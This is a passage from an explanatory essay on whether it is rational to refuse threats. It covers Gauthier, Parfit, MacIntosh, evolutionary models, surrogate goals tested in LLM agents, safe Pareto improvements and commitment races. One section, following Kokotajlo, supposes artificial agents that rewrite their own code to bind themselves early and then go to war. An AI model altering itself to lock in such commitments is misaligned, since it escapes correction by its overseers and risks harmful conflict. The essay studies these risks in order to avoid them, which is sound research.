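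Gauthier thinks the farmer should return the help anyway. Keeping the promise leaves him better off than if he had never made it, because without it he would have had to harvest alone. For the same reason, Gauthier would drink the toxin, since $1,000,000 and a day's illness are better than neither. He argues that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube in one's mouth, if necessary, so that a timer could deliver the toxin at eight. He concludes that it must also be rational simply to decide to drink it, which achieves the same thing without the unpleasant night.

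The vow about the lane is different. If the neighbour stops helping and the farmer lets the lane go, the farmer gets his worst outcome. Without the vow, he would have maintained the lane alone and got his second-best outcome. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational. A rational person who knows this can't sincerely make the threat.

He changed his mind because someone whose threat fails learns that making it was not his best course of action, even if he reasonably believed it was. If he carries out the threat anyway, he ignores what he has learned. A farmer who receives help in return for a promise learns no such thing, because the promise got him what he wanted.

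By this standard, a vow to refuse is more like the vow about the lane than the promise about the harvest. The target has to keep the vow only if it fails to deter the threatener, and keeping it then leaves him worse off than if he had never made it.

Gauthier makes an exception for policies. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. On a particular occasion, retaliating may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But retaliating can still be rational if the firm is better off than it would have been without the policy. Similarly, if a target refuses every demand and one refusal does him more harm than good, he can defend it by pointing to the demands he has avoided.

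The exception doesn't cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who had to carry them out. The disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so a rational person can't sincerely make such a threat, even if it would almost certainly work. Refusing a lethal threat is usually a disaster of this kind. So on the later view, the man on the island can't rationally refuse, and he couldn't sincerely have intended to.

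This rules out some very useful policies. The shopkeeper facing the gang was about twice as likely to survive ten years if he always refused as if he always paid. But if a gunman came in the first week, refusing would leave him with about a 6% chance, compared with 30% if he had never had the policy. By Gauthier's later test, he can't rationally refuse at that point, and if he knows this, he can't sincerely adopt the policy.

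Gauthier acknowledges that his account has drawbacks like this, and they affect promises too. In one of his examples, a farmer values harvesting alone at 5. Exchanging help with his neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, so it is worth 6.4 on average. The neighbour will help only if the farmer promises to return the help whatever happens. But if the exchange turned out to be worth nothing, the farmer would be worse off for having promised, and would then break his word. So he can't sincerely make the promise, and he has to harvest alone, which is worth only 5.

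MacIntosh argues that neither of Gauthier's theories would make even the harvest promise believable. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer's disposition to return the help has already secured what he wanted from it, and the best disposition for him is now to break his word. By Gauthier's own standard, he should switch to it. The neighbour can foresee this, so he won't help. MacIntosh proposes that the farmer change what he wants, so that he would prefer to keep his word.

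### Parfit's reply

Gauthier's test also seems to count the shopkeeper's refusal as rational if the first demand comes after six years, though it would have been irrational in the first week. Counting only the next ten years, a shopkeeper who always pays can expect to live for about 5.8 of them. One who always refuses and gets his first demand after six years has already lived longer than that, so even if he refuses and dies, he will have done better than if he had never adopted the policy.

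Parfit uses the same feature against Gauthier. Suppose that the man on the island would have died some time ago if he hadn't become someone who ignores threats. His disposition has made his life go better on the whole, even if it is about to kill him. Parfit considers three principles that Gauthier might use to decide whether it is rational to act on a disposition:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if … | Refusing the coconut | Refusing it when the disposition once saved his life |
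|---|---|---|
| he had good reason to expect that acquiring it would improve his life | Rational | Rational |
| he still has reason to believe that acquiring it improved his life | Irrational | Rational |
| he has reason to believe that having it now improves his life | Irrational | Irrational |

Parfit finds the second principle hard to believe. Gratitude might make it reasonable to keep a burdensome promise after benefiting from being trustworthy, but it is hard to see why a man should die by acting on a disposition because it once saved him. To rule out slavery as the alternative, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. It would now be rational for him to lose his disposition if he could, so it can hardly be rational to die by acting on it.

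The third principle avoids this result, but Parfit argues that Gauthier would have to give up his defence of morality if he adopted it. Being trustworthy benefits people mainly while they are negotiating agreements. When the time comes to keep one, they would often do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break their word.

The man might instead have become someone who ignored all threats except those that would be disastrous to ignore. But a threatener who could read his intentions would then make only threats of that kind. Parfit quotes Gauthier as saying that any such exception might reasonably have seemed, in advance, to make the disposition less valuable, and Parfit accepts this for the sake of the example.

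Parfit himself thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In his best-known example, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children, one by one, unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, and he can't call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

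While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that these acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts now achieve nothing, but they still result from a useful disposition, so Gauthier has to call them rational. This seems a strong objection to the general claim that acts are rational if they result from a useful disposition.

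Gauthier also thought the standard theory was defective because people who followed it could do worse than people who didn't. Parfit takes the standard theory to be that an act is rational if it gives the agent the best prospects. He agrees that someone who always acted this way might do badly, because others would exclude him from agreements or make him their slave. But under the theory, Parfit argues, it would then be rational for that person to become trustworthy or start ignoring threats, since acquiring those dispositions would give him the best prospects. Some of the person's later acts would be irrational under the theory, but Parfit doesn't think this makes the theory false.

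The same is true if he would do better by believing a different theory. Suppose a demon rewards people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie. They would have a good practical reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false. Gauthier had argued that the standard theory implies that we should adopt his theory instead. Parfit cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory must be false. If the standard theory is false, the fact that it implies we should adopt Gauthier's theory is no evidence that Gauthier's theory is true.

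On Parfit's view, the man on the island was right to become someone who ignores threats, but he will be acting irrationally if he ignores this one and dies. Parfit allows that the man might be excused from some criticism if he can't stop himself, but his refusal would still be irrational.

Parfit thinks that all the benefit comes from the disposition, and that the acts it leads to are just unwelcome side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it should also be rational to act as though one had. FDT's defenders can reply to Parfit that whether the benefit can be separated from the act depends on what the threatener detects. If she detects only a disposition that the man could later drop, it can protect him, and he can still give her the coconut if she has a lapse and threatens him anyway. But if she accurately predicts his response, he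 is protected only if he really would refuse, so he can't have that protection and also give in when threatened.

The reply works against a threatener who decides whether to make a threat by predicting how the target will respond, but it doesn't answer Parfit's main point, that refusing doesn't help the man once she has made the threat.

### Judging strategies instead of acts

More recently, philosophers have questioned whether an agent's own preferences can justify judging his strategy instead of his acts. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), Johanna Thoma begins by assuming that a rational agent acts well in light of his preferences over outcomes. On the usual view, these are the preferences he has when he acts. On that view, a strategy that served him well earlier gives him no reason to do something he now expects to turn out worse.

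Thoma's main argument is about cases in which preferences change. At the start of a coffee break, someone prefers watching one episode of a television series to watching none, and none to two. After the first episode, she would rather watch a second. If she foresees this and can't bind herself to stop after one, she won't watch any.

Gauthier's method seems to help her. She resolves to watch one episode and then stop, and she keeps to this because, even after the first episode, she prefers having watched one to having watched none. But Thoma objects that by then she would prefer to watch two. If strategies are judged by her present preferences, the best one lets her watch the second episode, even though her earlier preferences support a different strategy.

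The man on the island needn't have this problem. If he has always preferred living without a coconut to dying with one, that preference provides a fixed standard for comparing strategies. The ordinary objection still applies, because refusing now leads to an outcome he likes less than the one he would get by giving in.

But people's preferences often do change when they are in danger. Suppose the man would rather die than be a slave while he is safe, but wants to live no matter what once he sees the bomb. By his new preferences, the best strategy would have been to seem unyielding for as long as that worked and then hand over the coconut. A defender of refusal can't simply say that refusing was the best strategy by the man's own preferences, because those preferences have changed.

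The defender could reply that the man's preferences reflect what he really values when he is calm, but not when he panics. Thoma argues that appealing to a stable standard like this usually makes the argument about strategies redundant. If the man values his freedom more than his life, and handing over the coconut would make him a slave, then refusing is rational simply because it serves what he values most.

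## Values that favour refusal for its own sake

A captive who values refusal more than a one-in-four chance of life doesn't need to commit herself to refusing in advance. When the bear comes, she stands still because she wants to. Other values can have the same effect, though they don't all protect against the same threats. Someone who hates giving in will refuse every demand. Someone who cares about justice will refuse a robber but may pay a creditor who threatens to sue. Someone who cares about revenge may hand over the money and hunt the threatener down afterwards, which deters only threateners who foresee it.

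Most people who want to live don't value refusing threats for its own sake strongly enough to die for it. Could a rational person come to value it that strongly because doing so would be useful?

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that a rational person would. His main case is Kavka's problem of nuclear deterrence, faced by a leader who wants as little harm as possible. The argument runs as follows:

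1. A rational choice is one that best serves the preferences a person has when she makes it.
2. The leader can deter an attack only if she would find it rational to retaliate.
3. She would find it rational only if she then preferred retaliating to limiting the harm.
4. Coming to prefer this now would best serve her present aim, because it makes an attack unlikely.
5. So she should come to prefer it. If the attack happens anyway, retaliating will be rational by the preferences she then has.

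Gauthier had to say that it can be rational to act against one's own preferences. MacIntosh avoids this by changing the preferences.

He illustrates step 4 with numbers. Refraining from retaliation would certainly spare 50 harms. Coming to prefer retaliation has a 99% chance of preventing 100 harms and a 1% chance of ending in 100, so it is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100, or 98. (MacIntosh gives 97.9.) Since 98 is more than 50, the leader's hatred of harm gives her a reason to come to prefer retaliation, even though she would then inflict harm in some cases.

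MacIntosh wants the leader's values to change as little as possible. The leader should still hate harm, except when she is retaliating against an attacker whom her readiness to retaliate could have deterred. If she discovers that the enemy would have attacked whatever she wanted, she has no reason to retaliate.

By the same reasoning, Parfit's man on the island should keep wanting to live, but should come to prefer death to giving a coconut to a threatener who considers how her targets respond. He could still give one to a lunatic who threatens everyone regardless of how they respond. This exception saves him from dying when his refusal would deter no one, but it also gives a calculating threatener a reason to pretend to be a lunatic.

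### Whether the old ends still count

The man changed his preferences to live. Once the threatener is holding the bomb, the change has failed to prevent the threat, so it seems he should change them back.

MacIntosh replies that a person's reason for having a preference can differ from what he prefers. The man came to value refusal because valuing it was useful, but he now values it for its own sake. Changing back would help him survive, but survival is no longer what he wants most in this situation, so changing back would be a mistake by his current standards.

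This reply works if the man's preferences have changed, but it is harder to see how the argument could change them. MacIntosh considers an objection he credits to the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel. An argument that it would be useful to prefer something seems to give us only a reason to *want* to prefer it. If someone offers you money to admire a bad painting, you have a reason to wish you admired it, but the painting looks no better. MacIntosh answers that in cases like the leader's, showing that a preference is worth having also shows that its object is worth preferring. He compares the change in preference to the way a rational person's beliefs respond to new evidence without any effort.

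The comparison seems weak. Evidence bears on whether a belief is true, but the usefulness of valuing refusal has no bearing on whether a coconut is worth dying for. MacIntosh agrees that it would be irrational to adopt a belief because it was useful, but he thinks no similar standard applies to basic preferences. He also concedes that real people may not be able to change their preferences this way. They might need conditioning, and they should then take its drawbacks into account. His everyday example is a teenager who wants acceptance and learns that he will get it only if he stops caring what others think of him.

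Kavka, who refereed the paper, worried about a regress. If each preference is justified only because it serves an earlier one, it is unclear why satisfying any of them should matter. MacIntosh answers that the earliest preferences need no justification. People are born wanting food and air, and can reasonably go on wanting them unless some other preference would serve those wants better.

In his later paper on Gauthier, MacIntosh argues that theories that forbid such changes in what a person wants contradict themselves. Suppose a hypnotist could make the leader want to retaliate, and seeing him would serve her aim. A theory that requires her to advance her aim then requires her to see him. If the theory also forbids her to form an intention to act against that aim, it implies that she should not see him. MacIntosh concludes that there can be no aim that a rational person must always keep.

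A theory can avoid giving the leader conflicting advice about whether to see the hypnotist by judging the visit only by its effects, as Parfit does. On his view, she should go, and she will be acting irrationally if she later retaliates, which may be an uncomfortable position.

If MacIntosh is right, an agent who starts out caring only about survival can come to value refusal for its own sake as well. When he is threatened, his refusal no longer rests on his wish to live, although he would never have come to value refusal without that wish. But he has a reason to change his values only if doing so improves his chances of survival, which it never does when paying is perfectly safe.

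### Preferences that evolve

People may also have such values without ever having chosen them. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed treating preferences as a product of evolution, which is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, an individual's preferences determine his behaviour, which affects his fitness (how many offspring he leaves), and the preferences of the fittest individuals spread. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces the idea to several earlier economists, including Gary Becker and Robert Frank.

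Fitness here plays the part that survival plays in the argument about threats. Do individuals who care only about fitness end up with the most of it? Suppose that a meeting between a threatener and a target has these effects:

| Outcome | Threatener's fitness | Target's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no threat | 0 | 10 |
| She threatens him and he complies | 4 | 6 |
| She threatens him and he fights | −5 | 1 |

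A target who wants only fitness will comply with a threat, because complying gives him 6 and fighting gives him 1. The threatener foresees this, so she threatens him and he gets 6. If a target would rather fight than give in, and the threatener can see this, she leaves him alone and he gets 10. He ends up fitter than the first target because he cares about something other than fitness.

This relies on her seeing what he wants. Suppose she can tell with probability *q*, and otherwise learns nothing about him. Let *r* be the proportion of targets who would fight. When she can't read a target, threatening him is worth this much to her on average:

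4(1 − *r*) − 5*r* = 4 − 9*r*

That is positive if refusers make up less than 4/9 of the population, in which case she threatens everyone she can't read. A complier gets 6 whether she reads him or not. A refuser gets 10 if she reads him and 1 if she doesn't, an average of 1 + 9*q*. Refusers therefore do better only if *q* is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. If fighting left the target with a fitness of 0 instead of 1, the threshold would be 60%.

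Once refusers make up more than 4/9 of the population, the threatener stops threatening people she can't read. Refusers then always get 10, while compliers get 10 − 4*q* because she still threatens the ones she recognises, so refusers do better whenever *q* is above zero. If people are hard to read, refusers therefore die out when they are rare and take over when they are common. Compliers also benefit from living among refusers, since a threatener who can't tell them apart leaves both alone.

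An FDT agent who wanted only fitness could do as well as the refuser if threateners could read his policy equally well. Assuming refusers were rare, he would refuse when *q* was above 5/9 and comply when it was lower. A target who simply prefers fighting would keep fighting even among people who couldn't read him, and would then average less than 6. He doesn't need to commit himself to refusing, but he also can't switch to complying when his temper no longer deters threats.

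He also has to worry about impostors, targets who look like refusers but give in when threatened. If they make up a proportion *m* of the targets who look like refusers, threatening one of those targets is worth 4*m* − 5(1 − *m*), or 9*m* − 5, to the threatener, so she holds off until *m* passes 5/9. Impostors do as well as real refusers when she leaves them alone and better when she threatens them. If they lose nothing by faking the look, they will spread until the threats return.

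### What the general models add

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies two-person games between randomly matched players. When players can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs measured in fitness, and every strict equilibrium is stable. An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by changing plans alone. In the example, threatening and complying form a strict equilibrium, because the threatener would lose 4 by holding back and the target would lose 5 by fighting. This suggests that extortion can persist when nobody can see who would resist.

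When players can observe preferences perfectly, Dekel and colleagues found that a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning roughly that the players couldn't have achieved a higher total fitness. That counts against fighting, but it doesn't favour the target over the threatener, because peace and successful extortion both produce a total of 10 and differ only in who gets it.

The target in the example does well because the threatener cares only about her own fitness and therefore backs off. But her preferences could evolve too. If she enjoyed threatening people enough to do it whatever they were like, a refuser would get 1 even if his temper were plainly visible. Threateners and targets may also be separate populations, as predators and prey are. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) reports that which preferences are stable depends heavily on the number of populations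 and on the definition of stability.

The stability of an equilibrium depends on how clearly players see each other's preferences, as well as how often. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can make a strict equilibrium unstable. Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* that if a signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable, no matter how often players receive it.

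A clear glimpse can protect a rare refuser better than a constant but unreliable one. Suppose the threatener always sees her target but misreads him 10% of the time. Of 1,000 targets, ten are refusers. Nine of them look like refusers, but so do 99 of the 990 compliers. Someone who looks like a refuser therefore has only about an 8% chance of being one, and she threatens him anyway. Looking like a refuser starts to protect him only when refusers make up more than about 8% of the population.

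### Anger and honour

Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can solve commitment problems of this kind. An angry man wants to hit back even when he will lose more than he gains, and a man with a sense of honour would be ashamed to give in. Such feelings leave him worse off once someone has threatened him, but they can prevent threats if other people know about them. Frank thought people often do know, because faces and voices are hard to control completely and because character affects reputation. He expected some impostors to succeed, since checking whether a display is real takes effort.

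Experiments support the claim that people will give up money to refuse. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving them both with nothing. People often reject small offers, even from strangers they will never meet. In 2009 Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues changed the rules so that a rejection cost the proposer nothing. Between 30% and 40% of players still rejected unfair offers, though they could neither punish anyone nor gain anything.

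There is also some evidence that people can predict whether others will cooperate. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) let students talk in small groups for half an hour before they played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each could cooperate or defect. Students whose partners expected them to defect defected about twice as often as the average student.

But people are poor at spotting lies. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put average accuracy at 54%, where guessing would give 50%. A threatener who could read 8% of her targets and guessed about the rest would be equally accurate, but rare refusers in the example need her to read 56%. Judging a neighbour's temper may be much easier than catching a stranger in a lie, so this doesn't refute Frank, but it does suggest that anger protects people better among acquaintances than among strangers.

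Honour can make people hold their ground at some risk. In a 1996 experiment by Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues, a large man walked towards students in a narrow corridor. Students from the southern United States usually gave way when he was about nine feet away, but those who had just been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. Nisbett had also found that white men in the South were more likely than those in the North to commit homicide during arguments. A sense of honour may deter some challenges, but it also makes the rest more dangerous, especially when both men have it.

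None of these experiments shows that anger evolved as a commitment device. If early humans dealt mostly with people they would meet again, a habit of retaliating could have benefited them through its effect on their reputation. People might then carry the habit into anonymous experiments, where it no longer benefits them. The experiments also involved only small sums or brief discomfort, so they don't show how many people would act on anger if it meant losing their lives.

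### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Values can also protect a target without making him more likely to refuse. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, something extra to care about that can be lost without real harm, so that threateners will aim at that instead.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain surrogate goals with the example of a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob makes his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is equally likely to work. If the agent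 refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

In the fitness example, suppose a target gives in to 80% of threats. The threatener then gains 2.2 on average, and the target gets 5. If the threatener instead threatens a surrogate goal and the target gives in just as often, the threatener still gains 2.2. But a failed threat now leaves the target with 10 instead of 1, so the target's average rises to 6.8.

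For a surrogate goal to work, the agent has to care about it as much as he does about the real harm. If he remembers that burning money can't hurt him and refuses more often, Alice will go back to the threat that works. She also has to believe he cares. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, though this could backfire if she never notices the surrogate goal.

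Researchers tested whether language models could respond to ordinary and surrogate threats in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat and a pointless one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money.

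Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods did much better:

- fine-tuning the model on examples that paired surrogate threats with its usual responses to ordinary ones;
- asking it in separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses slightly better, but the three-step method interfered less with other behaviour. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

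The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) are now several generations old. The experiment also tested only the target's side. No threatener chose between the two threats, so the experiment doesn't show that surrogate goals would deflect real threats.

A surrogate goal suits Bob because he and his agent are separate. If he adopted the goal himself to protect his life, he would have to dread having $100 burned as much as his own death. He might survive a failed threat and still feel that the worst had happened. As with MacIntosh's change of preferences, a result that is good by his old values may be terrible by his new ones. Surrogate goals also don't stop extortion, since Alice can demand as much as before.

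### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022 called a safe Pareto improvement. Such an improvement changes a game so that no player is worse off, whatever the players would otherwise have done, and at least one is better off in some outcome. The players don't have to agree on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on chicken. Player 2 has an extra option, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so they assume that she would never concede. Before playing, both agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and to let the result settle what they actually do:

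| What they write (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 3 of his 8. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay in the same proportions. Two people can accept this agreement even if both expect to win.

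The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that players never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second is less likely to hold for people, who may be bolder when a collision means losing 2 instead of 9, even if every other payoff has changed in proportion.

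Changing an agent's goals, as Bob does, requires other players to see how the agent decides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, think this is impossible when people decide in their own heads. They therefore study promises that others can check afterwards, such as an agreement to follow what the papers say. They prove that if such agreements may use lotteries over the original outcomes, a computer can quickly determine whether any of them would be a safe improvement. If players can only promise to give up options, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method for large games.

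The 2026 paper proves when such agreements exist if players can also destroy some of their own gains, pay each other or sell a financial contract to an outsider. In tests on random games with three to nine options per player, 50,000 of each size, payments made safe improvements much more common but also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which one to adopt.

Payments wouldn't help in the fitness example. Peace and extortion both yield the maximum total of 10, so neither player can gain in either outcome unless the other loses. Each player's payoffs in those two outcomes must therefore stay the same. New payoffs have to be a straight-line function of the old ones, so keeping these two the same also keeps the rest the same, including the payoffs from a fight.

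The players could do better by selling a contract to an outsider. They would agree never to fight, and to pay the contract's holder 14, the amount a fight wastes, whenever they would otherwise have fought. A buyer who thought this had a 10% chance of happening might pay 1.4 for the contract, and each player would keep 0.7 whatever happened.

But this assumes that players can transfer utility freely and without limit. A target can't compensate an investor with the value of his own life. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because it needs no transfers. But the target has to acquire the goal, and the threatener has to learn of it, before she decides what to threaten.

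## How early a commitment can safely be fixed

A vow, a change of values or a surrogate goal deters a threatener only if it is in place when she decides what to do. That seems to be a reason to commit as early as possible, but the earlier an agent commits, the less he knows about the threats he will face. The threatener also has the same reason to commit early.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes what can go wrong when agents choose only by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. Of two such agents, whoever learns of the other's commitment before making their own will therefore adapt to it. So each wants to commit before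 finding out what the other has done, and even before thinking hard about it.

"Before" refers here to what each agent knew when he committed, not to clock time. This is close to the idea of logical time. A driver who works out by reasoning alone that his opponent will never swerve is under the same pressure to yield as one who sees her throw away her steering wheel.

The game of chicken shows how the race works. Suppose that these are the payoffs, with the first driver's given first:

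| | Second driver yields | Second driver holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| First driver holds firm | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose neither driver can commit in advance. If one driver holds firm with probability *p*, then holding firm is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, to the other, and yielding is worth −*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10%. If both drivers hold firm 10% of the time, neither can do better by changing plans alone, and they crash in 1% of games.

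Now suppose that each driver can throw away his steering wheel beforehand. If only one does, the other sees it and yields. If both do it without seeing each other, they crash. If both keep their wheels, suppose that they agree to yield. A driver deciding whether to throw away his wheel then faces the payoffs in the table, so he gains by doing it only if he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other driver is doing the same. The drivers are still playing chicken, but they are playing it earlier, when they know less about each other.

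The more a driver fears a crash, the surer he has to be that his opponent still has her steering wheel before he throws away his own. If he counts a crash as a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the highest chance he can accept that she has already thrown hers away falls from 10% to 0.1%. Someone who puts survival above everything else will keep his wheel if there is any chance that she has thrown hers away. An opponent who knows this and has less to lose can safely commit against him.

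### Two ideas of fairness

Even agents who only want to protect themselves can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

Both solutions are respectable ideas of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

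Suppose Ann and Ben each gain nothing without a deal and could each gain at most 10. Ben can have his full 10 while Ann has 5, but each further point for Ann lowers his gain by 2. The Nash solution gives Ann 5 and Ben 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. Suppose also that, without either setting out to exploit the other, Ann has bound herself to fight anyone who offers her less than 6.7 and Ben has bound himself to fight anyone who offers him less than 10. Then no deal can satisfy both.

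Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem may still commit too early, because each can gain by committing sooner than the rest, although all would benefit if everyone thought for longer. He admits that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He thinks this is partly because people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an artificial agent might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily for the family, she couldn't make herself do it. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything at the time.

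He calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. The example of Ann and Ben still shows that a willingness to fight for a fair share isn't enough to keep the peace, because the two sides may disagree about what share is fair.

### Threateners can commit too

The case for refusing threats relied on a threatener who adapts to her target. The mechanical blackmailer runs her program only if she expects him to pay. But she could decide in advance to run it on everyone and accept the damage whenever someone refuses. A target's policy of refusing would then have no effect on whether she threatened him.

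He might respond by refusing most blackmailers but paying any who would have threatened him whatever his policy was. The possible results are:

| | He refuses everyone | He pays those who would have threatened him anyway |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens only likely payers | No threat | No threat |
| She threatens everyone | Each loses $1,000,000 | He pays her $1,000 |

The more flexible policy never does worse against a given blackmailer, but it rewards blackmailers for committing to threaten everyone. Suppose that a fraction *k* of them would threaten everyone regardless, and that the rest would do so only if it paid. Refusing everyone costs the target *k* × $1,000,000 on average. The flexible policy costs him $1,000, because it gives every blackmailer a reason to commit. Refusing everyone is therefore better if *k* is below 1 in 1,000.

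The blackmailer's calculation is almost the same. If she commits, she gains $1,000 from each flexible target and loses $1,000,000 on each target who refuses everyone, so committing pays only if fewer than 1 in 1,001 targets refuse everyone. Each side should commit if it is nearly certain that the other hasn't.

Updateless choice doesn't break this tie, because both sides can use it. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that when two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are more or less back in a simultaneous game of chicken. Each has a reason to be bold if it expects the other to give way, and the two may start with different expectations.

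The costs can break the tie, though. With these sums, a blackmailer who threatened 1,000 people, ten of whom refused, would collect $990,000 and lose $10,000,000. Each refuser also helps the other targets by making it less profitable to threaten everyone. But if refusals cost her little, threatening everyone could be profitable even if most targets refused. Whether refusers can expect not to be threatened depends on figures like these, which can't be derived from any decision theory.

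DiGiovanni expects that capable agents will usually avoid disastrous conflicts and that most won't make extreme demands, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He objects only to the claim that good decision theory guarantees this.

### Policies are only as good as the beliefs behind them

Any mistakes in an updateless agent's starting beliefs carry over into the policy he follows. Suppose each driver begins by thinking there is a 5% chance the other will commit. Throwing away the wheel then seems to be worth 0.45 on average, and keeping it −0.05. Both throw their wheels away and get −10, because each calculated correctly from a mistaken belief about the other.

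Either driver could have avoided the crash by checking what the other had done and yielding if necessary. But if one driver knows that the other will check and then yield, she can safely throw away her steering wheel. The same difficulty arises with any fact an agent might learn. If he lets his choice depend on it, he can adapt to the circumstances, but anyone who can predict how he will react may be able to exploit him. To weigh that benefit against the risk, he has to guess what sort of people he will meet. He can't escape the problem by learning everything and then choosing what to ignore, because what he has learned will affect that choice too.

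Updateless choice doesn't require ignorance. The agent can learn anything and then do what his earlier self would have wanted him to do on learning it, so at worst he acts as he would have if he hadn't found out. But his earlier self, who knew less, decides which information should make a difference. The captive in the forest could make a sensible policy about the emperor's bear because she knew its habits and the emperor's accuracy. If she had fixed her policy as a child, she might have resolved to stand still in front of every bear, including wild ones, when no emperor was there to read her face.

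Another reply is that a driver can discourage bold commitments by sometimes refusing to yield to them. Suppose he holds firm slightly more than one time in eleven when he sees that his opponent has thrown away her wheel. Her average payoff falls below zero, so she would have done better to keep her wheel and let both of them yield. His average falls from −1 to about −1.8, which may be worth it if he seldom has to do this.

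DiGiovanni discusses a general form of this strategy, in which an agent makes a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He thinks it prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response. But the agent avoids making his own policy depend on the other side's, so that they can't exploit him, and the other side may be doing the same. If the other driver threw away her steering wheel without considering how the agent would respond, he crashes one time in eleven without deterring anyone.

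Capable agents will not necessarily all reason alike. DiGiovanni argues that two agents can accept the same decision theory but still describe a problem differently or notice different evidence about each other. They may also have to bargain over something important long before they reach their full capability.

### Slowing the race down

Agents that can't agree on what is fair might still agree on a procedure for handling the disagreement. DiGiovanni considers one suggested by Yudkowsky, in which each side starts from the deal it thinks fair and then offers a series of concessions. Each concession leaves the side that makes it much worse off and the other side slightly worse off.

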